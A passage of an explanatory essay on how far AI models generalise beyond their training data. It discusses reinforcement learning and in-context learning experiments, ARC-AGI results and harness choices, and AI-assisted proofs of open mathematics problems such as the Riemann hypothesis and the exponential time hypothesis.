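Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points. The researchers conclude that such gains occur only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of the model's ability, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Practising on much easier or much harder problems brought little or no gain of this kind.

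This would explain much of the earlier disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues used functions that nobody had written about before. People who build RL environments likewise want problems that a model already solves sometimes, and developers can look for new ones as the model improves.

A second experiment tested whether a skill learned in one setting carries over to another. Models were pretrained on problems of every length in one setting, but on only a few short problems with two operations in the other. They were then trained on both settings with reinforcement learning. If the second setting had made up 0.1% of the pretraining examples or less, the models still couldn't solve its longer problems. If it had made up 1%, they learned to solve problems with as many as 20 operations,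 and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

So reinforcement learning needed something in pretraining to build on, but not an example of every kind of problem the model would later solve. This is encouraging for developers who want a model to generalise, though 1% of the pretraining text in this experiment would be about 100 million tokens, which is far more than a handful of examples. The same threshold may not apply to a large model with far more varied training.

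### Demonstrations and rewards on altered tasks

Reinforcement learning may also affect how well a skill works when the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two tasks, using a model with 11 billion weights.

In the first task, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a queen, a two and two aces, for example, the training rule allows (10 + 1 + 1) × 2 = 24. Under the test rule the same method gives 28, so the model has to use 12 × 2 × 1 × 1 instead. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and took the test with relative ones such as "left".

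| Accuracy under the new rules | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Street directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The harm from supervised fine-tuning is more striking than the benefit of reinforcement learning, especially in the card game, where reinforcement learning produced a gain of 3.5 points. Chu and colleagues also found that some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was useful because it taught the model to write its answers in the required format.

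Later work found that models trained on demonstrations can generalise too, despite the general law that the paper's title suggests. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) returned to the card game and attributed much of the failure to training with instructions that never varied. A model that always trains with "a queen counts as 10" can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly during training. When the instructions varied, models trained with supervised fine-tuning handled new ones well, and demonstrations with written reasoning also helped on harder problems.

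In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that training transferred to a wider set of tasks. They fine-tuned two models, each with 8 billion weights, on worked solutions to abstract logic and number problems. Accuracy on realistic tasks, such as detective puzzles and checking claims from Twitter, rose by up to 14.6 points. But when the worked solutions came from a weaker teacher, one of the models got worse in 43 of 48 comparisons on the abstract problems.

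How developers prepare the demonstrations therefore matters a lot. As in Li and Webb's pattern games, variety can remove a shortcut that would otherwise work on every training example.

### From mathematics to other subjects

A new card value is a small change, and developers would gain much more if practice in mathematics also improved a model's science, planning or writing. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas.

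The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of one model, with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning often made the model lose general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal states and word choices much more than reinforcement learning did. This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while demonstrations push it towards another writer's way of answering.

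Even within mathematics, the kind of novelty matters. *OMEGA* (2025) distinguishes three:

- Exploratory problems require a known skill on a more complex case.
- Compositional problems require two skills that the model has practised separately.
- Transformative problems require a new strategy, because the familiar one no longer works well.

Reinforcement learning strongly improved performance on the individual skills, often raising accuracy above 69%. But models that had learned two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings. The training deliberately left out every problem that combined the two skills, so the weak results on composition agree with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed to combine functions after practising them only one at a time.

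In programming, however, practising skills separately was enough for a model to learn to combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights to write simulations of objects moving in boxes. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a rotating box. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 60–70% of problems that combined complications, up from almost none. The paper suggests that a programmer can often combine code by joining two modules, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning. The model still scored near zero on simulations with a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. This matches *OMEGA*'s result for new strategies.

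### Household tasks the model never practised

ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, tests transfer when a model must act and respond to what happens. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights on four kinds of chore, including heating an object and putting it somewhere. They then tested it on two kinds it hadn't practised, cooling an object and moving two objects. They also tried "meta-RL", which rewards a model for improving over several attempts at the same task and has it write down what went wrong after each attempt.

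| Success rate | Heating (practised) | Cooling (new) | Two objects (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 44.8% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Meta-RL | 89.5% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both new chores by about 15 points, so the training transferred. But heating improved almost three times as much, even though a person would find cooling an apple nearly the same job as heating one. Supporters of the view that each ability needs its own training data could fairly cite that gap.

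The meta-RL results suggest that the gap depends partly on what developers reward. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had a success rate of 41.6% on the first attempt and 44.1% within three attempts, while the meta-RL model's rate rose from 42.4% to 55.9%. After ordinary training, the model had few different approaches to try when it failed, much as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

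### Tasks that a program cannot check

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't determine whether a legal strategy is wise or an essay is worth reading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect little transfer from tasks a program can check to those it can't. Late in pretraining, a model can learn perhaps 3 bits of information from each token. A reward for success or failure carries at most one bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens, or even a million, before receiving it. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning therefore makes models much better at the tasks developers choose, with fewer unexpected gains on other tasks than pretraining used to bring.

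This is a hypothesis, and a caveat in the essay is that some bits are worth far more than others. Choosing the best of 1,000 methods that a model already has takes only about 10 bits. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out old abilities, it can therefore have broad effects with very little information. Sparse rewards should be a bigger obstacle to teaching entirely new methods.

Product releases can't settle the question, because when a new model is better at both mathematics and legal work, its developer may have trained it on legal tasks too, with experts or another model grading the answers. A better test would be to take one pretrained model, apply reinforcement learning only to mathematics and programming, and have people compare its work in other fields before and after, without knowing which version they are reading. Huan and colleagues did something similar with their 14-billion-weight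 model, though they mostly used tests with known answers.

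## Can a model learn an unfamiliar task on the spot?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and requires a developer, a grader and many attempts. A user with an unfamiliar task can only describe it in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. If models can learn a task that way, gaps in their training data matter much less. But the prompt may only bring out an ability the model already gained in training.

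### Teaching a task or pointing to one

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth review with no label. One account of in-context learning is that the model works out from the four examples what the labels mean and how to assign them. The other is that it learned to judge reviews in pretraining and uses the examples only to identify which skill to apply. Chollet's comparison of a prompt to a search query fits the second account.

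In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving the examples in the prompt random labels, so that a positive review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3, though it should have fallen sharply if the models were learning the task from the examples. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Models with extra training in using prompt examples relied almost entirely on these simpler features. For models of that time, then, the examples mostly helped them identify a task they already knew.

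In 2023 Wei and colleagues at Google reversed every label instead of choosing them at random. Small models kept giving the usual answers, while the largest, such as the 540-billion-weight version of PaLM, tended to follow the examples and call good reviews "negative". So a large enough model can take a rule from the prompt even when the rule contradicts its training.

Reversing two labels is a small change for a model that can already judge a review. Learning a new language is a better test. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5, which learned from this material to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied it. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from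 its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

### Functions the model has never met

Researchers can fully control how novel a task is if they train a small model only on mathematics. If one apple and one pear cost 6 euros together, and two apples and one pear cost 9, then each fruit costs 3 euros, so two apples and four pears cost 18. The total is a linear function of the amounts bought, and working out the prices from a list of purchases is linear regression.

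Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on a version of this with 20 prices, which could be fractions or negative numbers. Every training example was a series of purchases at a new set of random prices, and the model had to predict each total from the purchases before it. With its weights frozen, the model did almost as well on new price lists as least squares, the standard statistical method for finding the best-fitting prices.

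The model can't have done this just by recalling a price list from training. It had trained on about 32 million lists, but there are so many ways to choose 20 prices that even the list closest to a new one would usually be some way off. Garg and colleagues calculated that using the closest list would give an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. After 40 purchases, the model's error was below 0.001.

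A network can fit prices to data even though its weights are fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in late 2022 that one layer of a simplified transformer can use the examples in the prompt to carry out a step of gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust weights. The number of possible steps depends on the number of layers, which is why Byrnes thinks this kind of learning soon reaches a limit.

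### How many different tasks it takes

Garg and colleagues used new prices for every training example, whereas real training data repeat the same tasks many times. Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), limited the number of price lists and kept total training fixed at 128 million series of purchases. The model trained on each list 2 million times when there were 64 lists, and about 44,000 times when there were 2,900.

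A model can predict the totals in two ways. If it only ever meets the lists from its training, the best method is to compare the purchases with every known list and take an average of the lists, giving each one this weight:

weight of a list ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise that the researchers added to the totals. Suppose the training data contained just two price lists. An apple costs 2 euros and a pear 3 on list A, and they cost 4 and 1 on list B. A new shop charges 3 euros for each, and the model sees the two purchases from before, with totals of 6 and 9 euros.

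- List A predicts 5 and 7, so its squared errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5.
- List B predicts 5 and 9, so its squared errors add up to 1.

With σ² = 0.25, list B gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The model therefore predicts that two apples and four pears cost 12 euros, when they cost 18. More purchases won't improve the prediction much, because the true prices are on neither list.

The other method, ridge regression, finds the best-fitting prices directly, with a slight pull towards zero. After the same two purchases, it estimates 3.20 euros for an apple and 2.40 for a pear, which makes the total 16. Further purchases bring the total closer to 18. The method works just as well on a list that never appeared in training.

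Raventós and colleagues found that a model trained on up to about 64 lists behaved like the first method and failed on new lists. Above a threshold number of lists, the model behaved like ridge regression and could handle new ones. In a small transformer the threshold was about 2^11.5, or 2,900 lists, and above it the model learned much as it would have with an endless supply. Training for four times as long made little difference, so the number of different tasks mattered more than the amount of training on each.

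This is surprising because the first method gives the lowest possible loss on the training data. Above the threshold, the model could learn new tasks because it used a method that was slightly worse on the old ones. This resembles the compression argument, in which a model learns a general rule because there are too many cases to store. But here the general rule is not the best fit to the training distribution, so an analysis of the loss alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

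The new lists did come from the same source as the old ones, and all of them were linear. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) tested transformers on functions outside the families they were trained on. When the training mixed families, such as linear functions and sine waves, a model could identify the family from the prompt and then predict almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. But it often did badly on a weighted average of a linear function and a sine wave, although it could predict each type separately. It also failed on waves that rose and fell faster than any in its training.

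The experiments suggest that a model can learn new tasks on the spot within the range its training covered. Nobody knows how wide that range is for a frontier model trained on trillions of tokens. Some readers took the experiments as proof that transformers can't generalise, but they are weaker evidence than that, because training on two or three families doesn't reward a model for learning to combine them.

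### Grids with a hidden rule

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to find out, using tasks that people pick up quickly.

In one puzzle from the public ARC-AGI-1 set, each example pairs a 3 × 3 grid with a 9 × 9 grid. Some cells of the small grid are coloured and the rest are black. The solver has to notice that the large grid is made of nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid, and that a block contains a copy of the whole small grid if its cell is coloured and is empty otherwise. The solver then gets a new small grid and must draw the large one. Other puzzles have different rules, and the solver sees only a handful of examples for each puzzle.

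ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer reasoning. A puzzle may need several rules applied in order, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2.

Early programs made slow progress. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The main advance of the 2024 competition was test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the examples of each puzzle during the test. Unlike in-context learning, this changes the model's weights. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, notes that systems which do all their task-specific learning this way can outperform pretrained models.

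The other advance was step-by-step reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, however much text they had trained on. With reasoning, scores rose quickly, though at first the best ones were expensive. ARC Prize reported three results on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
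| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, in a system that repeatedly refines its answers | 54% | About $30 |

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 board in up to 16 colours and may be able to press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural signs such as green for "go", and they used long runs of random moves to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

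A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, compared with a typical successful human tester:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The ratio is capped at 1.15, and later levels count for more than early ones. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean the model never finished or finished slowly.

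Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. People therefore solve 100% of the games only in the sense that someone finished each one, and an ordinary person would fail some. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones.

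These are the scores on the 55 secret games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At the launch in March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models in the spring sometimes beat a level without understanding it, and couldn't use that success to work out which actions were right. By September, according to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, since a model that efficient would score close to 100%.

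### What a player may remember

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what it keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, and condensed the history when it grew too long.

In July, OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning kept and old moves summarised, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

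Chollet accepted part of this criticism. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. The distinction matters because a specialised harness can hide a lack of learning. One such harness, whose developers had supplied the strategy, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

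The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that a comparison of models should set 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, because both scores come from ARC Prize's own software. But the 99.9% is arguably a fairer measure of whether Astra can learn a new game, since human players remember why they made their earlier moves. Because its weights are frozen, Astra can store what it learns only in its context, and it loses that learning if the harness deletes the context.

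Astra's runs also cost far more than a person's play. Averaged over 55 games, the Standard run at the highest reasoning setting cost about $475 a game, and the best Provider Adapter run cost about $342. Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, and ARC Prize calculates that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. On the Standard harness, the medium reasoning setting scored lower than the highest, at 38.6%, yet cost almost twice as much, because Astra needed more moves when it reasoned less about each one.

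### Learning the game or practising the genre

A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could mean that models have become better at learning, or that developers trained them on similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this training happened with the earlier editions, by accident or on purpose. A developer can ask a model to invent grid puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. These examples would cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model would have little left to work out in the test.

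*ARC-AGI-3* cites a reasoning trace from Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that the model had seen ARC data before. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC's files use 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which it must have learned from ARC data. This doesn't show how much the model practised on the puzzles, or that practice produced its score. The puzzles have been public since 2019 and people discuss them widely online, so it could have picked up the colours there.

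ARC Prize designed the secret games of the third edition to be unlike the public ones. It also compared games by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. Training on copies of the public games should therefore help less than it did with the grids.

It could still help a model learn the habits that such games reward, such as trying every key first. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 was the first of these models whose developer could have prepared it for the format. ARC Prize attributes its lead to stronger reasoning. But Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another,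 which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

Astra may have recognised the game and known its rules before the first move, rather than learning them as it played. The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That score could reflect familiarity with this kind of game, or Astra may have done its reasoning in the notes it wrote between moves.

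The regression experiments suggest that the two explanations are more compatible than they seem. Those transformers could learn new price lists on the spot because they had trained on thousands of others. If Astra trained on thousands of invented games, it may have gained a real ability to learn new ones, but only games of roughly the same kind. A sharp drop in performance on other kinds of games would count against general learning, but one private benchmark with a different model is too little evidence to establish such a drop.

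ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and says it meets the standard the test was built to set. The foundation was much more doubtful in April, when *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model's reasoning stays tied to what its training covered, and that machines able to adapt very efficiently were "well outside our reach". In September the foundation still declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

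### Video games from the shop

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen before. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their reasons. Designers build games around what people already understand from years of handling objects and moving about. Programs that learned games by reinforcement learning often failed when the design changed slightly. One type of curiosity-driven program may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while a typical person needs less than ten hours even when the mechanics are new.

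They wrote before the sharp rise on ARC-AGI-3, and their prediction has failed for small puzzle games. Some results on commercial games also count against it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The second result is better evidence, but the game is a sequel, and the training data probably contained a lot about the original.

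A model can fail at a game for reasons other than novelty. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested leading models from early 2026 on *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure that players have been writing guides to for decades. The models completed about 10% of it on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. They must have read about the game in training, yet they still played it poorly. They may have struggled to keep track of a long series of rooms and objects, which would hurt them in familiar games as well as new ones.

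Togelius and his colleagues propose a harder test, in which a model must play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store without having trained on them, and in about the time a person would need. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what makes those games difficult. Its boards don't change while the player thinks, its games take people about 20 minutes at most, and none of them requires language or everyday knowledge, such as what a door is for. Astra's score is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules from a few hundred moves. A 30-hour real-time game would also test whether the model can retain what it has learned.

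## What solutions to open research problems show

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data. A correct solution to an open problem is therefore much better evidence against recall than a high benchmark score. Between May and November 2026, AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including some of the most famous.

| Problem | Question | Claimed answer in 2026 |
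|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? | More than the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured (OpenAI, May) |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Can the equations for fluid flow produce an infinite speed? | Yes (OpenAI, September) |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Do errors in a standard estimate of the number of primes stay below a certain limit? | Yes (OpenAI, October) |
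| Exponential time hypothesis | Does a standard logic problem always take exponentially long in the worst case? | No (OpenAI, then Anthropic, October) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the errors in the prime estimate stay below a much tighter limit? | Yes (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November) |

A correct solution doesn't have to contain a new idea. It may already be in a paper that experts overlooked, or it may combine known methods. The system may also have tried a huge number of arguments until a checker accepted one.

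### Solutions already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

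Finding those papers was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI could help mathematicians most with such searches. But the episode gives little evidence about whether GPT-5 could solve a new problem.

If an AI system solves an obscure problem that few people have worked on, it is plausible that the solution came from an overlooked paper in its training data. That would be very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if it were true.

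A similar doubt arose in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, a search of published papers would not have revealed that the model already had access to the work. Confirming a finding in the laboratory doesn't establish who had the idea first.

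### What a computer can check

Many of the 2026 proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, so an argument with a mistake in it will fail even if it is fluent.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed to ask about an AI-written Lean proof. They are whether the formal statement matches the real problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean. The first question matters because a file could define "prime" wrongly, so that no number counts as prime. Any claim about all primes would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

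The Riemann hypothesis has passed all four tests. It concerns how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million, for example, and an estimate by Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on this kind of error:

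|number of primes up to *x* − estimate| ≤ *C* × √*x* × log *x*

Here *C* is a fixed number. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis replaces √*x*, which is *x*^0.5, with *x* raised to a larger power less than 1, such as *x*^0.9.

Alpöge published his proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so they could check that the code proved it and not a similar statement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written kernel found no errors.

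The status of the Navier–Stokes proof is less clear. OpenAI said Lean had certified it, according to Scientific American. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in a paper, which Torres also summarises, that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If an AI translates a flawed argument into Lean, it may repair or replace the argument, so a successful check does not show that the original is correct. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same equations. Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete.

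Much of OpenAI's largest release has also not been fully checked. The company published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) puts the number of results at 377, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts it at 706. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for his last two questions on many of the results. Even if every result is correct, calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model attempted.

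### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "A or B or not C". The solver has to decide whether all the conditions can be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try, about a thousand for 10 variables and a billion for 30.

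Good algorithms for 3-SAT avoid trying every assignment of true and false to the variables, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed must still grow exponentially. Under their exponential time hypothesis (ETH), there is some number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) time in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. If *c* were 0.1, every ten additional variables would double this minimum time. Researchers have used ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems also have no fast solution.

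On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that would make the hypothesis false. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* conditions, its running time is:

(*n* + *m*)^*O*(1) × 2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The notation *O* hides constants that don't depend on the size of the problem. The factor log log *n* / √log *n* takes the place of *c* and eventually falls towards zero, so no fixed *c* can work for every *n*.

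The factor falls extremely slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.5 for 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. So the algorithm is important for theory but unlikely to make any real program faster. Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

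OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. The running time proved in the Lean version is slightly slower than the paper's but still fast enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic then released its own disproof. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published plain-language explanations alongside Lean versions. Anthropic's paper came out after OpenAI's, so it may not be evidence that a second model found the idea independently.

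Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review. They asked OpenAI for all the raw data and wrote that their involvement should not count as certification. They had not given a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version of the proof by 28 October. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

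### New ideas or new combinations?

Experts who have had time to study an AI proof have mostly found familiar methods. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used existing mathematical tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to that problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

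The quasi-Riemann proof is more surprising, because mathematicians had long expected it to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said people had "toyed with" many of its ingredients but had not put them together.

People may have missed these combinations partly because they weren't looking for them. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks that belief in the unit distance conjecture held back progress, since few experts try to disprove something they think is true. Most researchers believed ETH too, although Williams had long doubted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can also discourage people from working on it, and he expects models to find more "easy"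 solutions to supposedly hard problems.

Combining known methods can still be a real achievement. If a field has 1,000 methods and a proof needs five of them, there are about 8 trillion possible sets, and the solver must also work out how to fit the five methods together. A model can't find the right set by copying, because no one has demonstrated it. This kind of composition is much more demanding than the kind in the Skill-Mix test.

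Nobody yet knows whether the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis contains new theory or is another combination of existing mathematics. In March Tao said a proof would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Keating's first impression, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was new theory.

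Some of the argument builds on earlier work. In a note that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls it a descendant of one that Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. His timeline of the work starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

The proof is also very hard to read. Claude's description in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. One team has since compressed the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not itself prove.

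In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight, so an AI-generated argument that gives none isn't a proof. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't affect whether a model has generalised. A model that finds a correct argument nobody has given before has gone beyond its training examples, whether or not anyone can follow it.

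### How much does search explain?

A system with a reliable checker can solve a research problem even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that the system may propose thousands of flawed arguments, because only arguments that pass the check count. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, 50,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including a correct one. A solved research problem is in effect a pass@k result with a large *k*, meaning that at least one of many attempts succeeded.

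Search can't make up for poor proposals. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct choices in a row, each from ten options. A system that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10^100 attempts, which is more than any computer could run. One that chooses correctly 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000. So even a very long search needs a model that is already good at choosing what to try, and on an open problem the model can't have learned the whole sequence of choices from an example.

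People also made some of the choices. Alpöge picked the overall approach and steered the work towards a simpler case that he understood. Claude then provided key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. This took months of repeated work by an expert. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta that Torres summarises. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance, although one prompt can start a long search.

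### Fields without a checker

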